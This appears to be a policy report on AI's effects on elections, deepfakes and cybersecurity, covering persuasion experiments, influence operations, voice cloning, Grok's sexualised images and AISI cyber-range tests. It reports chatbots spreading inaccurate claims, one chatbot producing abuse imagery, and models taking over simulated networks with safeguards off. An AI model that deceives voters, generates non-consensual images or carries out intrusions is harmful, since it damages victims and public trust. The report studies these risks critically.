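Larger models were more persuasive, but later training mattered more than size. Among models the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.8 points. Among the companies' own finished models, the estimated gain was only 0.3 points, with a margin of error from -1.2 to 1.9. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had given them different later training.

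Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a version of GPT-4o that scored at least twelve possible replies at each turn and chose the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The result is a problem for the AI Act's computing threshold, because training Llama 3.1 8B took less than a tenth of the calculations the threshold specifies. However, the small model did not achieve this alone, since it relied on GPT-4o to choose its replies.

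The best strategy was to fill the conversation with facts, or claims that sounded like facts. Instructions to do so raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Tailoring the arguments to each person, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point.

When the models made more claims, they also made more errors. Across the whole study, 81% of their claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate when it was told to concentrate on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points. In those conditions, a chat contained about 22 checkable claims, of which six or seven (30%) were inaccurate, compared with about one in the average condition.

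When researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. People seem to respond to the amount of apparent evidence a model presents, and models make more errors when they present more of it. An accurate chatbot with a political purpose could therefore probably shift opinions almost as well as a dishonest one, and fact-checking would not prevent that.

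*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) tested whether talking with an AI model changes support for candidates in real elections. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers ran similar experiments around the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections.

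The model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, voters on the opposing side shifted by about 10 points. These effects are larger than researchers usually find for video adverts. The effects in the US may have been smaller because Americans had little left to learn about Trump by late 2024. The models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, although all the models had instructions to stay truthful.

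Models have continued to improve. An early 2026 evidence review by Bengio and colleagues found that AI was at least as persuasive as ordinary people in conversation, but matched experts only in written messages. By June, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) had found that AI was more persuasive than experts in written conversation too.

### From agreement to votes

An opinion that someone reports just after a chat is a poor guide to how they will vote, because much of the change fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Some changes last longer. In a study of 2,190 people that Bengio and colleagues cite, a short exchange with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and the effect persisted two months later. But few people were trying to persuade those participants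 to believe the conspiracy theory again, whereas opposing sides in an election respond to each other every day.

A 12-point shift also measures how far opinions moved, not how many people changed sides. Someone who moves from 20 to 32 still disagrees, and only people near the middle are likely to switch. Participants in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which could have made them resist or report the change they thought the researchers wanted.

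Attention is probably the largest difference between the experiment and ordinary life. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, yet they continued for seven on average, so they must have found the conversations somewhat interesting. But they had already signed up for a paid survey, while a voter at home can leave a conversation at any time or never start one.

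Research on ordinary campaigning suggests that much of a message's effect can be lost before polling day. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments from the United States. Their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on which candidate people chose in general elections was zero. Chatbots may do better than leaflets and phone calls, but they face the same obstacles. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues have since argued, in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, that AI can influence what people do as well as what they think. Their work bears more directly on voting than studies of opinion do, but it doesn't establish that AI changes votes, because people vote in private and often weeks after any conversation.

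The effect of a persuasive chatbot on an election depends heavily on how many voters it reaches, as a rough calculation shows. If 1% of 20 million voters had a long chat with a bot that supports one candidate, there would be 200,000 chats. If 4% of those voters switched to that candidate from the main rival, and 40% of the 8,000 switches lasted until polling day, 3,200 votes would move and the gap between the candidates would change by 6,400. In Poland's presidential run-off in 2025, which had about 21 million voters, the gap was about 370,000. On these assumptions, the bot would need long conversations with more than 11 million people to overturn that result. If the gap were 6,000 votes, 200,000 chats would be enough.

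### How much false content does AI make?

Bengio and colleagues repeat the reassuring statistic that AI produces only about 1% of the content that fact-checkers mark as misleading on social media. Their source is a December 2024 post about that year's elections by Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta. The figure is therefore Meta's own count for its own platforms, and it is now two years old.

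Independent researchers have found higher shares elsewhere. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025) studied 91,452 posts on X that users had marked as misleading between January 2023 and January 2025, and classed about 5% as AI-made. The figure is approximate because the three assistants who checked a sample often disagreed about which posts were AI-made. The AI-made posts were more likely to go viral than the other misleading posts, but slightly less believable. About 30% of them were about entertainment, compared with 17% of the others. People may share a funny fake picture without believing it.

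The highest figures come from Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026). This group of fact-checkers and academics collected posts from France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain in October 2025. Of the false or misleading posts, 24% on TikTok and 19% on YouTube were made with AI, and few of those carried a label.

Those percentages are shares of false content, not of everything people watch. The researchers searched for five contentious topics, including health, migration and the war in Ukraine. They sampled posts in proportion to their views, and professional fact-checkers judged each one. About 25% of the TikTok posts were false or misleading, so AI-made falsehoods made up about 6% of what TikTok users saw on these topics. On YouTube, the figure was about 2%.

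The three studies cover different platforms and count different things, so they do not show a trend. A figure for Facebook and Instagram in 2024 also does not show that AI is marginal on TikTok today. On both video platforms, the largest share of AI-made falsehoods concerned health, including advice from invented doctors. Most of this material is not obviously political.

### Campaigns that investigators have found

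The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, tracks information manipulation campaigns by foreign states and their proxies. It counted 540 incidents in 2025 (EEAS, 2026). Operators used AI in 147 of them (27%), up from 41 incidents the year before. They used it to write near-identical articles in many languages, clone voices and illustrate fake news sites. Before Germany's parliamentary election, for instance, Russian-linked accounts spread AI-made pictures of a country overrun by chaos and crime.

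Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, describes this growth as exponential in her foreword, but her analysts found that most of the AI-made material was of poor quality and that few ordinary users liked or shared it. Average viewers could easily tell that the videos from two well-known Russian operations, Storm-1516 and Overload, were fake. The operators seemed to care more about producing a constant supply of content than about having a precise effect on a chosen audience.

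The EEAS does not monitor every region or language, and 88% of the content it recorded came from X, partly because researchers can get data from X more easily than from its rivals. A rise in AI use in this sample is good evidence of how propagandists work, but it is little help in estimating how many people they persuade.

OpenAI can see a part of these operations that the EU cannot, because some of the operators use ChatGPT. On 8 October 2026, it described two campaigns in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. In one, Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America. The centre's local staff wrote much of the published research themselves and apparently did not know who employed them, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The Russians used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, but mostly to write reports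 for their superiors.

The story that travelled furthest reached Europe. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russians said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported on one event, and Polish media then covered it. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera.

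OpenAI rated the Russian campaign five on a scale of impact, the second-highest level and the highest it had given any operation, as CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports. Yet most of that impact came from a false identity, some trusting teachers and news media in two countries. Some of the evidence also comes from what the operators told their bosses. They had reason to exaggerate, and even asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for.

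AI helped the Iranian campaign more. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI found that both campaigns reached more people by placing stories in established media than by posting from fake accounts.

Many false stories can spread without AI. *AI in the Democratic Sphere and the Electoral Process* (Farantouris, 2025), a study by a member of the European Parliament, lists examples from before the 2024 European elections. In Germany, for instance, people heard that ballot papers with a hole or a cut corner were invalid, when the marks were there to help blind voters. Officials saw more manipulation than usual before the elections but found no large-scale operation during the vote itself.

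### A fake recording in Slovakia

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election on 30 September 2023, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote, including by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both denied that the conversation took place, and fact-checkers found signs that AI had produced the recording. Slovak rules restrict campaigning and election coverage in the last two days before a vote, which made it harder to respond.

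Progressive Slovakia came second with 18% of the vote, behind Robert Fico's party Smer, which won 23%. Some late polls had shown a closer race, and commentators soon called this the first election that a deepfake had swung.

De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the Deepfake Hype*, reject that explanation. They point to low trust in institutions, years of pro-Russian disinformation and politicians who were willing to spread it. Nobody measured how many voters heard the recording, believed it and changed their vote as a result. It may have reduced Šimečka's support, but a five-point gap is a lot to attribute to one clip in two days. Its timing still shows that a deepfake could matter most just before a vote, when the false claim has no time to fade and its target has little time to answer.

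### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, had single-digit support in most polls before the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. He won the round with about 23% of the vote and declared that he had spent nothing on his campaign. On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence files about the campaign. Two days later, with the run-off due that weekend, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

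In the files, Romania's domestic intelligence service described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them dated from 2016 and had done almost nothing until then. One TikTok user had paid $381,000 in a month to people who promoted Georgescu. Influencers also received money for videos that described an ideal president without naming anyone, and other accounts filled the comments with Georgescu's name.

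TikTok's ranking system explains why such methods could work. The app chooses most of what people see, including many videos from accounts they do not follow, by predicting what will hold their attention. It shows a new video to some users and, if they watch, like or comment, shows it to more. A coordinated network can fake that early interest. The system then shows the video to real people, sparing the campaign the expense of reaching them, and their reactions spread it further. Romanian officials also complained that TikTok had not marked Georgescu's videos as a candidate's, which they said gave him an advantage.

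The campaign did not depend on generative AI. The candidate was real, and so were many of the videos of him speaking, riding a horse or practising judo. The campaign mainly deceived people about how popular he was and who was paying. AI could have made the accounts more convincing by giving each a distinct writing style, but a system that flagged every AI-made image would have missed most of the campaign.

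It is much less clear who organised the campaign and how many votes it won. The published files suggested that a state actor was involved and compared the campaign with Russian operations, but they contained no proof that Russia had directed it. The Romanian news site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced money for the influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, a governing party with its own candidate. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional lawyers, advised that courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone.

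The repeat election in May 2025 offers a partial check. The authorities had barred Georgescu from running. George Simion, another far-right candidate, who had Georgescu's support, won about 41% in the first round but lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan. Many voters clearly wanted such a candidate even without the original network. TikTok did not create the anger behind the vote, but it may have determined which far-right candidate benefited from it in 2024, and perhaps whether he reached the run-off.

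Ranking probably matters outside Romania too. According to Science Feedback, accounts on X that repeatedly posted false content received about ten times as much engagement per post in October 2025 as credible accounts with a similar following, up from about four times earlier that year. Users' tastes may explain part of the gap, but outsiders cannot separate the effect of taste from that of ranking without data that X does not provide. The European Commission opened a case against TikTok in December 2024 under the Digital Services Act, whose duties apply whether or not AI generated the posts.

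### Mistakes that nobody intended

Chatbots also misinform people without anyone intending to deceive them, usually in response to a user's question. They write answers by predicting plausible text, often after searching the web, and can rely on outdated pages, attribute a claim to the wrong source or make up missing details.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common was poor sourcing, which affected 31% of answers, while 20% had major errors of accuracy. One chatbot, for example, named Francis as the current pope months after his death.

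Tests of chatbots on election questions have found similar faults. AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch, two European research groups, questioned Microsoft's Bing Chat before the Swiss, Bavarian and Hessian elections of 2023. About a third of its answers contained factual errors, including wrong dates and invented scandals about candidates. Companies have since replaced these models, so the error rates from both tests don't describe the current versions. A wrong answer about when or where to vote is still a more direct threat than most propaganda, because it can make someone lose their vote without changing their mind.

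Chatbots can also give skewed voting advice. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority gave four chatbots the profiles of invented voters and asked which party suited each one. In 56% of cases the chatbots put one of the same two parties first, the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA, whatever the voter's views. For one chatbot the share was over 80%. Some other parties hardly ever came first, even for voters whose profiles matched them.

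Dutch voters already had websites such as StemWijzer, which ask people about a fixed list of policies and calculate which parties agree with them, using a method that anyone can inspect. The chatbots were more flexible but gave worse advice. Their constant tilt towards two parties matters because it would not cancel out across millions of voters, as random mistakes tend to. But the authority tested only the advice, not its effect on voters, some of whom would surely ignore it.

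### Is reach still the bottleneck?

In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai, two political communication researchers based in the Netherlands, argue that conversation could make AI far more influential than conventional campaign media. Their case rests partly on cost. Parties have always known that talking with voters works better than broadcasting to them, but they could never afford to talk to everyone. A person paid €15 an hour could hold about six nine-minute conversations in an hour, so a million conversations would cost €2.5 million in wages. A model can hold them for a small fraction of that, at any hour and in any language.

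Hackenburg and colleagues are more cautious about their own results, because the long, information-filled conversations they found most persuasive are the kind most people avoid when the subject is politics. Such conversations are cheap to run, but people still have to be willing to take part. A foreign agency that builds a political chatbot has as much difficulty attracting visitors as it would with a website. It could instead use AI-run accounts to argue with strangers on social media, but the strangers would have to reply, and platforms can block the accounts. The campaigns that the EEAS and OpenAI uncovered suggest that such operators still struggle to reach people.

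The companies behind popular assistants, by contrast, already have an audience. OpenAI said in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. Many of them will ask about politics unprompted, and an assistant's help with other requests can also influence their views. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, 1,506 people wrote about social media with the help of an AI that favoured one side. Their opinions moved 13 points towards that side, and fewer than 30% noticed the bias.

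The EEAS suspects a Russian network called Portal Kombat of flooding the web with articles so that chatbots will learn from them or cite them. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of its tests. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov and colleagues, 2025) found that four chatbots repeated Kremlin-linked claims in only about 5% of answers, mostly on obscure subjects where better sources were scarce. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. A Russian network can influence answers to questions that few people ask, but would find it much harder to outweigh ordinary reporting on a national election.

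A chatbot's owner could slant its answers by changing its instructions, without having to plant articles, and a government might press the owner to do so. The slant would reach users without adverts, influencers or fake accounts. Because each conversation is private, researchers would have to question the chatbot systematically, as the Dutch authority did, to notice it.

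## How much harm do faked voices, faces and sexual images do?

A fraudster with a cloned voice needs to fool only one person, whereas a political campaign needs a large audience. A faked sexual image can hurt its victim even if nobody believes it is real. Individual cases of both kinds of abuse are well documented, and analysts have found far more sexual fakes in the last two years than before. Estimates of how many people are harmed are much less reliable, particularly for fraud.

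### How the tools work

Voice-cloning programs learn the general patterns of human speech from recordings of many speakers, so to copy a new person they need only the features that make that voice distinctive. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes the two main parts of these programs, an encoder that turns a sample of the voice into a compact description and a decoder that applies that description to new text or to another recording. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) cloned the voices of 220 Americans with a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. They used two short recordings of each person, as much audio as a voicemail greeting and a holiday video could supply.

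Software can fake faces in a similar way. Face-swapping tools keep the movements in one person's video but replace that person's features with someone else's. Newer generators can produce the whole video. For an experiment on warnings in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) created a false confession by an invented influencer from a single three-minute video of an actor telling an unrelated story.

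"Undressing" tools can work from one photograph. The generator has learned from other images what bodies look like, and it replaces the clothes with an invented body that fits the pose and the light. It keeps the face, so friends and colleagues recognise the victim. Blackmailers once had to obtain a real intimate picture or trick someone into sending one, but now they can make a fake from a photo on a social media profile and threaten to send it to the person's family.

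The best-known fraud took place in 2024 at Arup, a British engineering company, where an employee transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was fake (Raza, *The Deepfakes We Missed*, 2026). Scams against families, such as a call from a "grandchild" in trouble, are more common but involve smaller sums. Fraudsters also use famous faces in adverts. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam adverts (The Brussels Times, *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*, 2026). The Commission found millions of deceptive adverts, which people in the EU saw billions of times. Some used AI to make public figures appear to recommend investments, but the totals cover scam adverts of every kind.

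### How well do people spot fakes?

Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study took a cloned voice for the real speaker about 80% of the time. The 304 participants heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both, without knowing that some voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical participant answered "same" in 83% of cases, compared with 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two different people with similar voices. The study did not measure how often scam calls succeed.

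Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and had to decide whether it was real or AI-made. They recognised 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, when guessing would have given 50%. If 10 of every 1,000 calls used a clone, a listener with these error rates would catch six of the clones and wrongly suspect more than 320 genuine callers. Outside a test, people are much less suspicious, so they would accuse fewer callers but also miss more clones.

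The participants did not know the speakers, and a mother might do better with her own daughter's voice. But she would also be frightened, and a poor phone line would hide some of the flaws. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately, so they suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. Hanging up and ringing the person on a number you already have is probably safer, because that works however good the clone is. A company can require a second person to confirm large payments through a separate channel.

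### Counting the victims

Surveys can reach victims who never went to the police or a newspaper. In May and June 2023, the polling firm YouGov questioned 16,693 adults in ten countries, including Belgium, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. About 2.2% said someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. At that rate, a country with 40 million adults would have almost 900,000 victims.

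The true figure could be higher, because some victims never learn that the images exist, or lower, because some respondents may have counted pictures edited without AI. The survey also excluded children and took place more than two years before the Grok scandal. Other forms of image-based sexual abuse were more common at the time. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) found that almost a quarter of respondents across several countries had experienced at least one form, with the lowest rates in Europe. Threats to share images were the most common form, and digitally altered images were the least common.

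The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, identified 13 AI-made abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, according to Raza. That is about 260 times as many, but the 2024 number was tiny, and the count includes only what the charity's analysts assessed. Children are sometimes the perpetrators as well. In South Korea in 2024, a wave of sexual deepfakes affected more than 500 schools, and over 80% of the identified suspects were minors.

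Europol, the EU's police agency, reported in April 2026 that criminals were producing more synthetic child abuse material and using generative AI to tailor and automate scams, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol warns AI, encryption are reshaping cybercrime's dark web economy*. Ta Nea's *«Καμπανάκι» Europol* (2026) gives the most specific figure, a rise of about 70% in reports of financial extortion between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. The newspaper mentions this rise alongside child sexual abuse but does not separate faked images from real ones, so AI's share of the increase is unknown.

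Fraud is even harder to count. A man who sends money to a caller posing as his grandson may never learn that the voice was synthetic, so he would report an ordinary phone scam. Raza notes that US statistics count some voice-clone fraud as business email scams. The losses run into billions of dollars, but nobody can say how much criminals would have stolen without AI.

Incident databases, which draw mostly on news reports, can't fill this gap. Newspapers may cover the first case of fake nude images of pupils in a region and ignore the twentieth, so recorded cases could fall while the abuse spreads. The Grok scandal might count as one incident, or as hundreds if a database counted articles, and neither number would measure how many people it hurt. Press attention also distorts comparisons between harms. Raza points out that one fake video of a head of state gets international coverage, whereas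 sexual images of private people and voice scams mostly appear in periodic summaries.

### Labels and watermarks

The AI Act's labelling duty has applied since August 2026. It can help only if people notice a label, trust it and then disregard what they have seen.

A working paper, *Do content warnings help people spot a deepfake*, reported that a warning doubled correct detection of a fake video from 10.7% to 21.6%. In the published version, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023), people in the UK watched five clips of the actor Tom Cruise after being told that at least one was a deepfake, but not which one. Just 21.6% chose only the fake, and 45% chose several clips, so they doubted at least one real video. Someone who picked a single clip at random would have been right 20% of the time.

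The 10.7% figure does not appear in the published article. Its unwarned participants were instead asked to report anything out of the ordinary, and about a third did so whether or not they had seen the fake. The experiment shows that people are bad at spotting a deepfake on their own. It did not test the kind of label the AI Act requires, which identifies the particular video as artificial.

Clark and Lewandowsky tested such a label in their second experiment, in which participants watched a deepfake of a fictional official admitting that he had taken a bribe. Without a warning, 86.5% judged him guilty on the basis of the video. Of those warned beforehand that the video was fake, 47.1% still did, compared with 10.4% of those who saw a version with the confession drowned out by noise. The warning therefore removed about half of the video's effect.

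Across the three experiments, about half of the participants who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it. These groups had only 30 to 52 people each, and the official and the influencer were both fictional. Some participants may have treated the confession as part of a fictional story, and people might judge a real neighbour more carefully. When Clark and Lewandowsky put the warning on a genuine video, the share of participants who judged the man guilty because of the video fell from 90% to 66%. A politician who persuaded a platform to label a genuine but embarrassing recording as fake could benefit from the same effect.

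A watermark is a faint pattern that a generator hides in the pixels or sound for software to detect later. Skilled users can remove the pattern, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can change the software so that it never adds one. Barrington and colleagues expect scammers to move to services without watermarks. A missing watermark is therefore poor evidence that a recording is real, but watermarks can still help platforms automatically label the output of honest users.

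Detectors that look for other traces of AI have developed unevenly. Raza classified 389 papers on detecting particular kinds of deepfake and found that 71% were about face videos of public figures. Only one was about sexual images made by the victim's peers, and none were about live scam calls. This is partly because researchers can easily collect videos of politicians, while the law forbids them to collect images of child abuse.

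Even a perfect detector or label would do little for the victims of fake sexual images. A girl whose classmates share a fake nude picture of her is humiliated whether or not they know it is fake. When the EU's new ban took effect, Henna Virkkunen argued that neither transparency nor removal after the harm was nearly enough, according to the Romanian article *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*.

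### Grok and the Digital Services Act

Grok is an AI chatbot that Elon Musk's company built into his social network, X. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and users began asking Grok to undress photographs of women and children. By the time X restricted the feature on 8 January, Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to estimates cited in The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) also reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

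Those are counts of images, and one person can appear in many. "Sexualised" also covers more than nudity. For example, Grok showed Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini. The scandal still showed how much easier the abuse becomes when one service makes and publishes the images. Users no longer needed to find a specialised app, and they had an audience as soon as the picture was ready.

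In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) quotes the Commission's questions, including whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok and whether X sent the Commission a risk report before adding the new functions. The Commission had fined X €120 million the month before, but for other breaches, such as misleading blue checkmarks.

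Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material a low risk. Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X or closely enough related that the reports had to cover it, though X might argue that it is a separate service. If the Commission disagreed with Vergnolle, any large platform could leave its riskiest feature out of its assessment by treating it as a separate product. The case was still undecided in early December 2026.

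### The ban on undressing tools

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban in the AI Act when it had not yet enforced the Digital Services Act. The criticism is fair for X, but the Digital Services Act does not require a small website that sells faked nude pictures to assess and reduce its risks. The AI Act's ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers providers of any size.

The ban covers tools designed to make the forbidden images, services without sufficient protection against such misuse, and deliberate use of AI to make the images, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The rule on protection matters most for general products such as Grok, whose owners can say they never intended the abuse. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, and victims can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans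 non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports.

Enforcement has barely begun. Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the ban's first day, according to research by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the national regulators that the AI Act requires, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Commission started by asking Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps out of their app stores, search results and social networks.

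That approach could make the tools much harder for a curious teenager to find, even if their makers are outside Europe. It would do less against someone who already has an open-weight image generator on a home computer, but criminal law can still apply to that person. In England and Wales, for example, the Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share, or threaten to share, an intimate image without consent, even if the image is a digital fake.

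## How much of a cyberattack can AI carry out in tests?

A cyberattack is an attempt to steal data or disrupt computers without permission, and it may start with a caller who clones a manager's voice to get a password. The most capable AI models of late 2026 can take over a well-protected simulated company network by themselves when their safeguards are off and nobody is defending the network. In 2023, models failed more than nine in ten of the security tasks that UK government testers rated as apprentice level. There is much less evidence on whether today's models can break into a network from outside and stay hidden from people looking for them.

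### The stages of an attack

Bengio and colleagues describe a cyberattack as a series of steps. Attackers choose a target, such as a hospital, and find out what computers and services it has. They look for a weakness, such as a software flaw or an employee's poor password. They use it to get in, often to a machine of little value such as a receptionist's laptop. They then move through the network, gaining wider permissions. Finally, they copy the patient records, lock them for ransom or destroy them.

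Because each stage depends on the one before, modest gains in skill can greatly increase the chance of completing an attack. Suppose a model succeeds at each of five stages 80% of the time and gets only one attempt. It completes the attack about 33% of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup>). If its success rate at each stage rises to 95%, it completes the attack about 77% of the time. Scores on tests of whole attacks can therefore jump suddenly while scores on tests of single skills rise steadily.

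Researchers use three main kinds of test. The first measures whether AI can find flaws in real software, which is one stage of an attack. The second uses security puzzles that each need a few particular skills. The third, a cyber range, is a simulated network that the model has to cross to reach a goal, so it combines several stages.

### Flaws in real software

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a contest from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the final in *SoK*. Seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source programs, including some that hospitals use, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. A system scored points for an input that made a program crash or misbehave, which proved the flaw was real, and more for a working repair.

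Together the seven systems found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37%. For the final, Bengio and colleagues instead report that one AI system found 77%. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives 77% as the total for all the teams. That figure divides the 54 finds by 70 planted flaws, a count DARPA later corrected to 63.

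Older tools could have found many of these flaws too. Zhang and colleagues tried a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks, and under favourable conditions it found 34 of the 63. The contestants found 22 that the fuzzer missed, so AI's added contribution was probably closer to a third of the planted flaws than to 86%. Language models helped most where an input had to follow strict rules. Random changes to a spreadsheet file usually make it unreadable, but a model can read the program's code and write a valid file that reaches the flaw.

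The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first announced 18 of these, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the finalists had found another 83 by March 2026 in a follow-up programme. Each successful task in the contest cost about $152.

Repairs were less reliable. When Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI agents the same flaws to fix, 38% of one agent's repairs and 46% of the other's passed the automatic checks but proved wrong when people inspected them. This is a problem for defenders, who need repairs that work without breaking anything else. Attackers also have more to do after they crash a program, because a crash doesn't by itself give them control of it.

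Such tests have largely become too easy to measure further progress in newer models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in 2026, scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model also scored 100% on Irregular's own tests of finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are a weaker guide to attacks on software whose code is secret, because results from tests that let a model read the code do not reliably carry over, as Bengio and colleagues note.

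### Weaknesses in cryptography

A flaw in a cryptographic standard could endanger every organisation that relies on it to keep messages secret or prove who sent them. Many cryptographic methods are secure only as long as nobody finds a fast way to solve a particular mathematical problem. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems lacked the precise numerical reasoning needed to break encryption. That judgement may be out of date, because it came before GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI reports has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

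A weakness can matter even if it does not break a cryptographic method outright. Each extra bit of key strength doubles an attacker's work, so an attack that cut a method's strength from 128 bits to 64 would divide the work by about 18 billion billion.

### Security puzzles

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks progress with capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the player breaks into a small prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Models' success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a summary by the UK's technology ministry (DSIT). No model could complete any of the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's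 cyber capabilities*.

AISI also estimates how long a task models can handle, measured by the time a human expert would need. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of task models can handle was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the length by about 2.8. The faster rate multiplies it by about 5.9, which would turn 16 minutes into about an hour and a half.

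Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, though each would take an expert at least eight hours. The set had no harder tasks, so AISI could not find the limit of the model's ability.

These estimates are rough. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. It also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), which makes models look weaker than they are. But METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, so AISI's choice of tasks probably doesn't explain the rapid growth.

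### From a weak network to a strong one

AISI's first cyber ranges simulated small networks with weak defences, and the model started with access to them. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on the technology that controls industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed at first because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, but a later version succeeded.

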